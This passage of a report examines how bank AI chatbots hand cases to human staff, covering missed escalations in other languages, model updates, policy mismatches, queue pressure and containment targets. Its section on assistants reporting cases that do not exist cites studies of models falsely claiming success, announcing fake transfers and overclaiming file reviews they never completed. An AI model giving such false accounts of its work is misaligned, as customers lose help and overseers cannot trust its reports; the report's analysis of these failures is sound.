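| Missed | 600 | 320 | 920 |
| Recall | 90% | 65% | 86.7% |

The bank also misses 920 cases in total, but this is a coincidence. Spanish speakers account for 13% of the cases that need a person but 35% of the missed cases. A manager who sees only the right-hand column would have no reason to look for a problem.

### Where the gap comes from

Suppose a Spanish-speaking customer rings the bank about a $240 payment and says "no fui yo" ("it wasn't me"). The phone system transcribes her speech, translates it into English, then checks the translation for escalation triggers. If the speech recogniser drops the first word, the transcript reads "fui yo" ("it was me"), and the later steps can't recover her meaning.

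Translation can also hide a complaint. "Me sacaron $240" means "they took $240 from me", but a poor translation could turn it into "they got me $240", which sounds like a refund.

If the bank looks for triggers in Spanish without translating first, it needs phrases that Spanish speakers use. An engineer who translates the English list word by word will add "disputa", which in everyday Spanish usually means a quarrel. Customers are more likely to write "no reconozco este cargo" ("I don't recognise this charge"). The CFPB considered relying on exact wording a particular problem for people with limited English, especially where a system was trained on few dialects.

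Small losses at each stage can combine into many missed escalations. If the transcript keeps the decisive words in 90% of Spanish calls, the translation keeps their meaning in 90% of those, and the detector recognises 80% of what remains, recall is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 65%, even though no single component performs badly. A perfect translator would raise recall only to 72%.

Signs of distress are harder to translate than disputed payments because people often express distress indirectly. A Spanish speaker who says she is "con el agua al cuello" (literally, "with water up to her neck") usually means that she is in serious trouble, often over money. A home insurer's system might take the phrase literally and open a flood claim instead of escalating the case. In US healthcare, the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024) calls dialects,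 expressions and regionalisms a key factor in accurate translation, and requires interpreters to preserve the speaker's tone and emotional level, which may be what triggers escalation for a vulnerable customer.

Many bilingual customers mix languages. "Me salió un charge de $240 y no fui yo" combines the English "charge" with the Spanish "no fui yo", so a Spanish keyword list containing "cargo" and an English one containing "wasn't me" both miss it. Running both lists on every message helps, provided they also contain "no fui yo".

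The bank's language records can also mislead it. A customer who opens with "Hi" and continues in Spanish may count as an English speaker for the whole conversation. Others write in English throughout because the app offers no other language. The regulators warn in their letter against assuming that someone who speaks some English can handle a technical subject in it. The bank's recall figure for English therefore includes people who struggled to explain themselves, and comparing languages won't reveal them.

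Reviewers who can't read the original conversations make the gap between languages look smaller than it is. Suppose 120 of the 320 missed Spanish cases were missed because the translation lost the customer's meaning. A reviewer who reads the same translation will find nothing wrong with those conversations, so the bank would count 200 misses instead of 320 and report a Spanish recall of 75% instead of 65%. The bank needs reviewers who read Spanish, and it has to measure their catch rate with mistakes planted in Spanish conversations.

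### Finding enough misses in the smaller language

Suppose 8,000 of the 92,000 conversations left with the AI system are in Spanish. A random sample of 1,000 from the 92,000 would contain about 87 Spanish conversations. If 320 of the 8,000 should have been escalated, a true elusion rate of 4%, reviewers would expect to find three or four missed escalations among those 87.

That is too few to measure the gap. About 13% of such samples would contain one Spanish miss or none. With one miss in 87, the estimate would be 92 missed cases and a recall of 87%, close to the English figure.

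The bank can therefore oversample Spanish conversations, just as it can sample higher-risk ones more heavily. In the second half of this table, reviewers read 500 Spanish conversations and slightly more English ones than before:

| Sample | Conversations read | Misses found | Estimated missed cases | Recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proportional** | | | | |
| English | 913 | 7 | 644 | 89% (80–95%) |
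| Spanish | 87 | 3 | 276 | 68% (43–91%) |
| **Spanish oversampled** | | | | |
| English | 980 | 7 | 600 | 90% (81–96%) |
| Spanish | 500 | 20 | 320 | 65% (55–75%) |

With the proportional sample, the two intervals overlap so much that Spanish speakers might be getting better service than English speakers. With the larger Spanish sample, they don't overlap, so the bank can be confident the gap is real.

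Weighting each language by its number of conversations, as before, gives a total of 600 + 320 = 920 missed cases.

The extra 480 conversations take 96 hours to read, nearly twice the spare time that the bank's 15 reviewers have in a month. For a language with very few conversations, reading all of them may be simpler. If only 200 Vietnamese conversations a month stay with the AI system, one reviewer could read them all in 40 hours, and the count of missed escalations would have no sampling error.

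### What experiments have found

The closest experiment to the bank's problem comes from logistics, which isn't a regulated service. *From Synthetic to Native* (2026) tested how well models recognise what a customer wants, using about 30,000 real queries sorted into 13 broad intents and 17 narrower ones. The models trained on English, Spanish and Arabic, and the tests added Indonesian, Chinese and Thai. The models often looked more robust on machine-translated test queries than on queries customers had written in those languages.

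This warning also applies to escalation. A bank that translates its English test cases into Spanish will probably overestimate its Spanish recall, because translated messages lack the slang, spelling mistakes and mixed phrases of real ones. *From Synthetic to Native* also found that small models trained for the task were generally more reliable at recognising narrow intents than large commercial models working from a prompt. This is a reason to test a trained classifier alongside the language model, though telling parcel queries apart is a different task from recognising a disputed payment.

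Translated tests can also exaggerate a gap between languages. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, studied a standard set of maths problems available in many languages. At first, models consistently did worse outside English, even in widely used languages. The Google team then found translation errors in the problems and inconsistencies in how software extracted the models' answers. After they corrected both, most of the gap disappeared.

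A bank could easily count a correct Spanish answer as a missed escalation. This will happen if its test software accepts only the label "dispute" and the model answers "disputa". Spanish speakers should therefore write the test messages, and someone should read the recorded failures before engineers try to fix the model.

Some gaps look too large for test design alone to explain. *Left Behind* (2026) examined 2,000 model responses and found scores 13.8 to 16.7 percentage points lower in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English. The only model designed for broad language coverage did worst in the languages it was supposed to support, and answered in a related but wrong language.

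A supplier's list of supported languages is weak evidence of which languages a model will answer in. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), a position paper, describes models responding in languages they don't list when asked, and refusing in languages they do list. A bank therefore can't count on a model to refuse requests in a language that nobody has tested.

These results concern answers, not handoffs, and handoffs can increase as answers get worse. If the system detects that its Kazakh answers are poor, it may escalate more Kazakh conversations. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) offers some support for this. It tested software that estimates whether a model has invented its answer, using English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The models' accuracy fell sharply in the languages with less training data, but the detectors' accuracy often fell much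 less.

Even so, a detector that works almost as well can let through many more errors, because it has more of them to catch. Suppose a bank's system gives 1,000 answers in each of two languages:

| Invented example | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 200 |
| Share the detector catches | 80% | 75% |
| Wrong answers sent | 10 | 50 |

The detector's catch rate falls by only five points, but Bengali speakers receive five times as many wrong answers. The study built its factual questions by translating English ones, so real messages might be harder. Its best detectors used signals from inside the model, which a bank that rents a commercial model may not be able to access. A detector built to find wrong answers also won't detect when a customer asks for a person.

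*Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) includes a banking test in Wolof (spoken mainly in Senegal), French and English. The model has to sort 500 customer queries into 77 intents. The main score, macro-F1, combines precision and recall for each intent and gives all 77 equal weight, so a model that failed completely on one intent, such as unrecognised payments, would lose at most 1.3 points.

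If 500 queries are spread evenly, each intent gets only six or seven, so one mistake changes an intent's recall by about 15 points. The prompt also asks for a single intent, so when a customer mentions both an unknown payment and a bounced rent payment, only one of them can be counted. A bank could use such a test to compare models, but it would need many more examples of each trigger to measure missed escalations.

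### Blocking messages in other languages

NatWest avoids untested answers by blocking messages that aren't in English. Atreya and colleagues treat this partly as a security measure, and their testers included non-English prompts among the simulated attacks. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* supports this precaution, reporting that changing the language alone can make AI agents fail.

But a fraudster and a frightened customer may both write in Spanish, and the filter treats them alike. Atreya and colleagues don't say where blocked customers go next. If the filter runs before the agent that checks for vulnerable customers, blocked messages never reach that agent.

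What happens next determines whether blocking is safer than answering. Suppose the invented bank blocks all Spanish messages:

| What the bank does with Spanish messages | Warranted Spanish cases that reach a person | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the AI system answer | 600 | 86.7% |
| Blocks them with a notice in English, and nobody gets through | 0 | 78.0% |
| Blocks them and transfers everyone to Spanish-speaking staff | 920 | 91.3% |

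The middle row may look like an improvement in the bank's reports. If the bank doesn't count blocked messages as conversations, its figures omit all 920 Spanish cases, and its reported recall rises to 90% (5,400 of 6,000) while its real recall falls to 78%. The bank should therefore include blocked messages in both the count and the random sample.

The option in the bottom row would add 8,000 conversations a month, doubling the number the bank escalates now, so the bank would need roughly another 15 reviewers. The extra 1,600 hours of review equal five hours for each of the 320 cases that the AI system would have missed.

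A cheaper arrangement is to replace the model's answer with a notice in the customer's own language that a translator has checked in advance. The notice could ask what the problem is and offer buttons for a disputed payment, money trouble, a complaint or a person. Staff would then receive the urgent cases without answering every question about opening hours. A phone number in the notice helps only if someone who answers it speaks the customer's language.

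EU law requires a lender that explains its loans in Polish to provide human intervention in Polish too, so it couldn't meet that duty with staff who speak only English.

### Medicare's test calls

Regulators can check access in other languages by phoning call centres. Private insurers run some of the plans in Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), has test callers phone those insurers' call centres each year.

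In the monitoring calls described in CMS's *2022 Part C and Part D Call Center Monitoring* (2021), callers used Spanish, Cantonese, Mandarin, Vietnamese, French or Tagalog, or English in Puerto Rico, where Spanish is the main language. A call succeeded if the caller confirmed, within eight minutes of reaching an employee, that the employee could answer questions through an interpreter.

If the phone menu was only in English, a caller testing another language pressed nothing, as a customer who didn't understand the menu might. The call failed if the menu repeated until time ran out, so CMS told insurers to make their menus connect silent callers to a person. CMS didn't count a request to leave a phone number as a success. An employee could pass by transferring the call to the right department, but not by telling the caller to ring another number.

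A bank could test its chatbot in the same way. Spanish-speaking testers could write "no reconozco este cargo" ("I don't recognise this charge"), ignore any instructions in English, and record whether a Spanish speaker takes over. Unlike the Medicare callers, who mainly ask about benefits, they would also test whether the chatbot recognises an escalation trigger.

The legal standard requires interpreters to be available within eight minutes for 80% of the calls that need one, according to a court opinion on FindLaw. In that case, the insurer Humana challenged a 3.5-star rating for its handling of callers with limited English. The dispute was over three test calls, which shows the weakness of small samples. In its *Defendants Appendix re Cross Motion for Summary Judgment and Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Humana argued that CMS had made a calculation error or relied on inaccurate data.

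Failing three of 30 test calls would lower an insurer's success rate to 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 98%. The ratings also affect insurers' income. LanguageLine, which sells interpreting services, cites an estimate of $12.7 billion in quality bonus payments for 2025.

LanguageLine adds that only access to an interpreter counts towards the star rating. CMS uses the accuracy of the answers to check compliance, so an insurer can earn a good rating for providing an interpreter even when its employee gives the wrong answer.

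CMS is dropping the interpreter measure starting with the 2028 ratings (Holland & Knight, 2026). Bass, Berry & Sims' *CMS Finalizes Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* attributes this to high performance and little variation between plans. The 80% standard is a separate regulation, but insurers will have less financial reason to exceed it.

High scores are better evidence of good service for speakers of the tested languages than for other callers. LanguageLine's *CMS Call Center Monitoring Study* lists the same six foreign languages for 2025, so an insurer could do well on the test and still have no interpreter for a caller who speaks Korean.

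### Human review of machine translation

A US health rule requires people to check some translations before anyone relies on them. The rule falls under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health care. It covers health insurers that receive federal funds (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025, *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*), but not ordinary banking.

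According to eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three situations:

- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access;
- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A message that explains why an insurer refused a claim could meet all three conditions. The regulators' letter allows the review to happen later in an emergency, as soon as practicable. If a translation needs no review, patients should get a warning that it may contain errors. The letter also says an employee's own claim to speak a language isn't sufficient proof of skill, so an insurer can't rely on an employee just because they say they know some Vietnamese.

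This rule is hard to apply in live chat because a translator can't check each sentence while the customer waits. An insurer could have translators approve a set of fixed answers in advance and have bilingual staff handle everything else that is critical.

The regulators define machine translation as text-based, while Youdelman and de Kervor include speech. An insurer whose voice assistant translates phone calls would need legal advice on which definition applies.

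The wording may also leave a gap for language models that write directly in Spanish. The rule refers to an underlying text and source documents, and such an answer may have neither. The rule's general duties would still require the insurer to provide accurate and timely language help, but the specific requirement for a human check might not apply. A wrong answer written in Spanish harms the customer as much as a wrong translation does.

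### Spain's official languages

Spain's customer service law, Ley 10/2025, bases language duties on where the customer lives. It covers energy, water, transport and financial services, among others. In regions with more than one official language, customers can ask for service in any of them if the firm operates there, according to the text in the official gazette, BOE (2025). A customer in Catalonia can therefore ask for Catalan even if she speaks perfect Spanish, but a Romanian speaker in Madrid has no similar right.

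The law also requires firms to train both the staff who serve customers and those who design and manage automated systems, and that training must include the regional official languages. This could prevent problems such as an engineer writing escalation triggers only in Spanish for Catalan customers.

For banks and insurers, sector rules take precedence, and the general law covers what they leave out. Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2026) explain that insurers must accept complaints in Spanish, and also in a region's own language if their service is aimed at customers there. They also report that the new rules forbid customers from making these complaints by phone. If an insurer blocked a customer's Catalan message and sent her to a phone line, she couldn't make her complaint there.

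Firms have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, according to Management Solutions, although the law's preamble refers to a transition of six months.

The law also requires firms to answer 95% of customers' requests for a person within three minutes on average, and customers can make these requests at any point in an automated conversation. The target isn't broken down by language. If 4% of an energy supplier's requests were for service in Basque and every one of those customers waited 20 minutes, the supplier could still report that it had answered 96% of requests on time.

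## What goes wrong when the procedure and the model diverge?

A bank can match its AI system to its review procedure at launch and still see the two drift apart. A supplier updates the model, a lawyer rewrites a policy page or a manager moves a threshold, while reviewers carry on with their old instructions. The last column of this table separates failures that someone has recorded from those that are only plausible so far:

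| Failure | First visible sign | Check that would reveal it | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update changes what the system escalates | The daily count for one trigger jumps or drops on the release date | Run both versions on the same messages | Live trial of several versions; small tests |
| The assistant reports a case that doesn't exist | A customer asks about a case that staff can't find | Match each promise to a record in the case system | Simulations |
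| A policy changes but the assistant's sources don't | Customers quote the assistant's answer to staff | Ask the assistant questions whose answers have changed | Court record of a contradiction, cause unknown |
| Managers escalate less because the queue is full | The queue shrinks although staff finish no more cases | Read a sample of the cases that the new threshold excludes | Plausible; one bank misjudged its staffing |
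| A category means different things to the system and reviewers | One team sends fewer cases than customers started | Compare the two counts every day | Regulator's findings, with no AI answers involved |
| Targets reward containment | Containment and repeat contacts rise together | Report missed cases beside containment | Plausible |

The official records behind this table concern an airline chatbot of unknown design and a credit card's dispute forms. Neither involves a language model answering a bank's customers.

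### An update changes what the system escalates

What reviewers are told to do depends on what the AI system does before they receive a case. Suppose a bank tells its disputes team not to ask customers whether they made a payment, because the system has already asked. If a new model skips that question, the team will open disputes for customers who merely didn't recognise a shop's trading name, even though the reviewers are correctly following instructions written for the old model.

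A trial in T-Tech's referral service provides the best live evidence that changing the model changes how many cases reach staff. Stoianov and colleagues randomly assigned 19,118 customers to the old bot or one of four new AI agents for nine days. Staff took part in 14.8% of conversations with one new agent and 21.4% with another. A team with just enough staff for the first agent would have received about 45% more cases after a switch to the second. The trial compared competing agents rather than successive versions of one product, and the researchers did not measure which conversations warranted escalation.

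A change to the prompt can have a similar effect. In an example from *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), someone removed a firm policy reminder from a prompt, and the measured rate of policy violations rose from 0.00 to 0.12 in a test before release. The team then restored the old prompt. The example may be an illustration rather than a real incident, but it shows how a test can catch the fault before it reaches customers.

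A supplier can change the model without any decision by the bank. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a supplier's new model doesn't trigger the firm's own change process, so the usual approvals never start. The paper proposes suspending the affected AI agent until it passes its tests again. A bank that followed this rule would need an older version to fall back on, or its staff would have to answer every customer in the meantime.

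*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a possible example from programming. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a security test. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the supplier's systems. Their test was small and manual, and language models can give different answers to the same request, so the single failure could also be due to chance.

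The same tests exposed a fault that could stop escalations altogether. Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in a layer of data that the task didn't specify. Routing code often needs an exact format. In *LLM Readiness Harness*, for instance, the model must return a field called "should_escalate" with the value true or false. If a new model put that field inside another layer, the code might not find it. Code that treats a missing value as "false" would then stop escalating, while the chatbot kept writing fluent replies. Treating a missing value as "true" and alerting an engineer would be safer.

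*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends asking the supplier for a fixed model version where one is available, and running the full test set after every update. It also suggests canary tests, a few messages chosen to reveal a change in behaviour quickly. A bank could send "That $240 wasn't me" through the system every hour and raise an alarm if no test case reached the disputes queue.

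For a fuller comparison, *RADE* (2026) defines behavioural drift as the share of requests for which two successive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or escalating:

drift = requests with a different outcome ÷ requests tested

A bank can run this measure on thousands of past messages without knowing the correct outcome for any of them in advance. Suppose both versions escalate 800 of 10,000 messages, but the new one no longer escalates 150 that the old one did and escalates 150 others instead. The total is unchanged, but drift is 300 ÷ 10,000 = 3%. The comparison identifies those 300 messages, and reviewers could read them all in 60 hours at 12 minutes each.

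Drift can be an improvement, because the new version may be correcting the old one's mistakes. The measure also misses changes in what the system says when the outcome stays the same. For example, both versions might escalate a disputed payment, but the new one might also promise the customer a refund by Friday. The bank therefore has to check the wording separately.

A model update can raise average accuracy while making some individual answers worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested the new model's confidence and several other signals on six benchmarks, and found that no single signal reliably identified the worse answers. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, while comparisons between the two versions worked better on harder maths and code. None of these tasks is customer service, but the result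 is a reason to read the changed cases instead of only those where the new model's confidence is low.

### The assistant reports a case that doesn't exist

A language model generates "I've opened a dispute for you" like any other sentence, so it can write this when no dispute exists, unless code connects the sentence to the dispute system. A false confirmation is worse than an honest refusal because the customer stops looking for help.

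Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often AI models claim success after failing a customer service task. The study covered 9,876 simulated conversations in which eight models handled airline, retail and telecoms requests. Software checked the final state of each simulated database and found that 1,730 conversations had failed. In 616 of those failures (36%, or about 6% of all conversations), the model's last message claimed success.

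The true number of false reassurances may be higher than 616. Advani used word patterns to classify the last message, and counted a statement that the customer was being transferred to a human agent as an admission of failure. The count would therefore exclude cases where the model announced a transfer but never made one, which the *MemComposer* grading instructions call a "fake transfer".

GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failed conversations, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. The Qwen model's long reasoning did not prevent these false claims, because it often reasoned that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. A bank that changed models could see many more false reports even if its procedure stayed the same.

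False claims ended nearly half of the failed airline and retail conversations but only 3% of the failed telecoms ones. In the telecoms simulation, the customer could check independently whether the problem was fixed. This may have discouraged false claims, although telecoms was the only service with such a check and it differed from the others in other ways. A bank could offer a similar check by showing every open dispute in its app, so that customers could see if theirs was missing.

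Reading the transcript is a poor way to find false claims of success. Advani measured how often AI judges rated a false claim as more suspicious than a real success. Guessing would give 50%, and the best judge reached 64%. Giving the judges a full description of the task didn't help, because they tended to take confident closing words as proof. A simple classifier trained on word counts reached about 83%.

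Advani also reports that when each method flagged 10% of conversations, the classifier found 72% of the false claims and the best judge 13%. This comparison exaggerates the gap. The published precision figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test conversations contained a false claim, compared with about 45% of the judge's. At that rate, even a perfect judge could find only about 22% of the false claims by flagging 10% of conversations.

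A bank owns its dispute system, so it has a better option than either method. Software can compare each promise with the bank's records, as it can with fake transfers, provided it checks the system that staff work from. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent booking a tour reported a payment confirmation that had never appeared. The agent then created real calendar entries from reservation details it had never seen. Anyone who checked only the calendar would have found evidence of a booking that might not exist.

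AI reviewers can also make false reports. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave AI agents sets of files to review. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of those incomplete runs ended with a report that claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. A bank that uses an AI agent to search 1,000 transcripts for missed escalations should therefore count the transcripts the agent opened.

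It is not known whether AI systems at banks make false reports this often. The customer in the CFPB's 2023 chatbot report was told twice that a dispute would be opened, and nobody opened one, but those promises may have come from people rather than an AI system.

### The policy changes but the assistant's sources don't

A bank may keep the same rule on its website, in the reviewers' manual, in the assistant's prompt and in the documents the assistant searches. If the bank updates only three of the four, the assistant can give an answer that is clear and polite but outdated.

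The best-known case of an assistant contradicting its owner's policy is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small claims tribunal in Canada. According to the decision, Jake Moffatt visited the airline's website on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died. The chatbot told them that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel.

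Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the refund on 17 November. On 5 February 2023, Moffatt emailed the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and three days later an employee admitted that it contained "misleading words". The airline noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but still refused the refund.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

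The decision establishes that the chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy, but not why. Someone may have changed the policy without updating the chatbot, or the chatbot's text may have been wrong from the start. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, so the case isn't evidence that a language model invented the answer.

Either way, a reviewer could have found the conflict in a minute by opening the link in the chatbot's answer, which led to the correct rule. Software could make the same comparison for every answer that cites a page. The first visible sign of the problem came later, when a customer sent the chatbot's words back to the airline. Staff who receive such a message should report the chatbot's answer as well as deal with the claim, because other customers may have received the same answer.

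Comparing an answer only with the assistant's own sources won't catch errors or omissions in those sources. An answer that repeats last year's fee will pass if the source still lists it. Stoianov and colleagues built their agent to state only what its sources supported, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the sources are correct or complete.

Their work also shows how much policy can be missing from those sources even before any rule changes. They compared 2,760 past replies by human staff with the assistant's documents and customer records. Only 54.8% of the replies had no unsupported claims. About half of the unsupported claims depended on customer records that the assistant lacked or had only in part. Others revealed rules that nobody had written down for the assistant. By the end of the exercise, the assistant's documents had grown by more than a third.

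A change in policy can also create missed escalations without any change in the AI system. Suppose a bank decides that from 1 March its hardship team must handle every message about bounced rent payments. It updates the reviewers' manual but not the list of triggers. The system continues to treat these messages as before, but each one it answers alone is now a missed escalation.

When a policy changes, the bank should write a few questions whose correct answers or destinations have changed and put them to the assistant on the day the new rule starts. If it still gives an old answer, the team can search its sources for the outdated text.

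### Managers escalate less because the queue is full

When more cases arrive than staff can handle, a manager can hire people, let customers wait, or raise the score a conversation needs before the system escalates it. Raising that threshold takes a minute, and any harm it causes doesn't appear on the queue report.

No public record shows a bank raising its escalation threshold to match its reviewers' capacity, but the arithmetic shows why one might be tempted to. Suppose the invented bank's new model escalates 12,000 cases a month, 8,000 of them warranted, and its 15 reviewers can handle only 8,250. If managers raise the threshold until only 8,250 cases get through, the backlog stops growing, waits get shorter, and containment rises from 88% to about 92%.

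The harm depends on which 3,750 cases now stay with the AI system:

| How well the score separates the cases | Warranted cases among the 3,750 | Recall afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Well: one in ten was warranted | 375 | 95% |
| No better than chance: two in three were warranted | 2,500 | 69% |

The bank can find out which case is closer to the truth by reading 200 of the excluded conversations, which would take 40 hours. It would expect to find about 20 missed escalations in the first case and 133 in the second, so the sample would be large enough to tell them apart. It would be sensible to require this review before any change of threshold becomes permanent, and to have someone who isn't responsible for the queue approve the change.

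In a documented case of misjudged capacity, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 90 job cuts in July 2025, 45 of them linked to a new voice bot on its customer enquiries line (American Banker, *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*). The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week (People Matters, *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*).

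The Finance Sector Union gives a different account in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the 45 job cuts and apologised.

A bank spokesperson told Information Age that the original assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and the jobs were therefore not redundant. The union gave a much more specific account, saying managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would continue for months.

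Both sides could have been right about the calls. A bot can answer 2,000 calls a week while the number reaching staff grows, if customers ring more often for other reasons. But the bank's figure looks small for 45 jobs. If each employee worked 37.5 hours a week, the 45 would work about 1,690 hours in total, and removing 2,000 calls would free that much time only if each call took about 50 minutes. The employees may have had other duties, and the bank may have expected the bot to take more calls later, so the calculation gives reason to question the estimate but doesn't prove how the bank made its mistake.

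None of these accounts mentions missed escalations or a change of threshold. The case shows that a bank can overestimate how much work its AI system has removed. If the bank had made the cuts while calls kept rising, managers would have faced the kind of queue that tempts them to raise the threshold.

A queue can also grow without more cases if each case takes longer. According to Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*, the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service found that AI had written or heavily assisted with up to a third of the complaints in a recent sample. Some cited invented laws, which caseworkers had to check, and some people answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages. Financial firms were seeing similar trends, though the Ombudsman didn't yet regard this as a major operational problem. A manager who tracks only the number of escalations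 would miss this extra work.

Legal time limits for reaching a person help only customers whose requests the software recognises. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from 1 January businesses in the state must try to connect customers stuck in a chatbot loop to a person within 15 minutes, or call them back. This should discourage firms from leaving people in long queues. But a firm with too few staff could appear to meet the limit if its software missed some requests for a person.

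### A category means different things to the system and reviewers

The clearest documented case involves the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple offered with the bank Goldman Sachs. Apple designed the software customers used, and Goldman had to investigate disputed transactions. Although the case involved no AI answer, it is relevant because a change to the software stopped disputes from reaching the people responsible for them.

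Customers could select a transaction on their phone, choose "Report an Issue", complete a form and send a prewritten message. The card agreement allowed customers to contact Goldman this way, so the message could count as a formal billing error notice under US credit card law. Apple added another form on 25 June 2020, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against the company. After sending the first message, some customers received a link with the words "We'll need a little more information about this transaction."

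When customers didn't complete the new form, Apple didn't send their disputes to Goldman. This happened to tens of thousands of billing error notices over at least 13 months. Neither company contacted those customers again or investigated their disputes. Some customers waited a long time for money they were owed, and some had the disputed amounts reported to credit agencies as unpaid.

Under the law, a customer had submitted a dispute when she sent a message with enough information, but Apple's software didn't treat the dispute as ready to send until she had completed the new form. The request for "a little more information" gave her no warning that nobody would investigate without it.

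An AI system could repeat this failure whenever a customer ignores a clarifying question. If the software labels the conversation "abandoned", a reviewer who searches only for conversations labelled "dispute" won't find it.

Daily counts of the disputes that customers began in messages and of those that reached Goldman would have revealed Apple's problem. From 25 June, the second count would have fallen further below the first. This check doesn't require judgement about individual cases or knowledge of how the software works. Someone then has to account for every missing dispute, including those where the customer stopped replying.

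Goldman missed legal deadlines on many of the disputes it did receive, so sending it more wouldn't have been enough. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against the bank found that between August 2019 and at least December 2021, it sent about 157,000 acknowledgements and about 145,000 letters explaining the outcome late or not at all. The law requires an acknowledgement within 30 days and a decision within two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days. A bank that counted only successful handoffs would have missed these failures.

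Both companies accepted the orders without admitting or denying the findings. Each had to test for legal compliance before materially changing how it handled disputes. Goldman also had to credit the full disputed amount whenever it missed the deadline for acknowledging a billing error. Under that rule, lost cases cost both the bank and the customer money, so managers have a reason to look for them.

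Apple's duties under its order have since ended. According to the CFPB's *Apple Inc* summary, the company paid a $25 million penalty and the regulator terminated the order on 22 September 2025.

### Targets reward containment

A manager with a containment target can weaken human review without meaning to. She might add one more clarifying question, move the "speak to a person" button to a second menu, and tell the assistant to try another solution before it transfers anyone. Each change could be reasonable, and each raises containment. Together they can keep many cases that warrant human review from reaching a person, even though the written procedure stays the same.

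T-Tech's trial shows how little containment can reveal about quality. Besides counting conversations that closed without a person, Stoianov and colleagues had experts look for critical errors in 800 conversations from each of the three agents they had trained themselves:

| Agent | Closed without a person | Conversations with a critical error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to imitate a stronger model | 82.2% | 3.1% |
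| Rewarded partly for matching staff's standard replies | 78.6% | 2.8% |
| Final version | 84.4% | 0.9% |

The first and last agents differ by only about two points in containment, but the first made more than three times as many critical errors. The final version did best on both measures, so high containment isn't necessarily a sign of bad service. But a target based on containment alone would have favoured the fourth new agent in the trial, GPT-5.5, which closed 85.2% of conversations, and the team published no critical-error rate for it.

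As a safeguard, the team refused to deploy any agent with a critical-error rate of 5% or more and tracked repeat contacts separately. Such a limit is a good idea, but 5% would be far too loose for a bank. It would allow almost 4,600 critical errors a month among the 92,000 conversations that the invented bank's system handles on its own.

Goldman was under financial pressure to launch the Apple Card on time, because its contract let Apple seek $25 million for each 90-day delay that Goldman caused. Four days before the launch, Goldman's board heard in a presentation that the disputes system was "not fully ready" but that there were "no significant impediments to launch". The CFPB didn't find that the contract caused the later failures, so that link is plausible but unproven.

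A bank can weaken the incentive by sampling the conversations that stayed with the AI system and charging missed escalations to the same budget as staff time. Suppose a manager prevents 1,000 warranted escalations a month. At £5 each, she saves £5,000 in reviewers' time. If each missed case costs an average of £200 in refunds, compensation and extra work, the bank loses £200,000. Without the sampling and charges, the saving appears in that month's accounts, but most of the loss appears later and in other teams' budgets.
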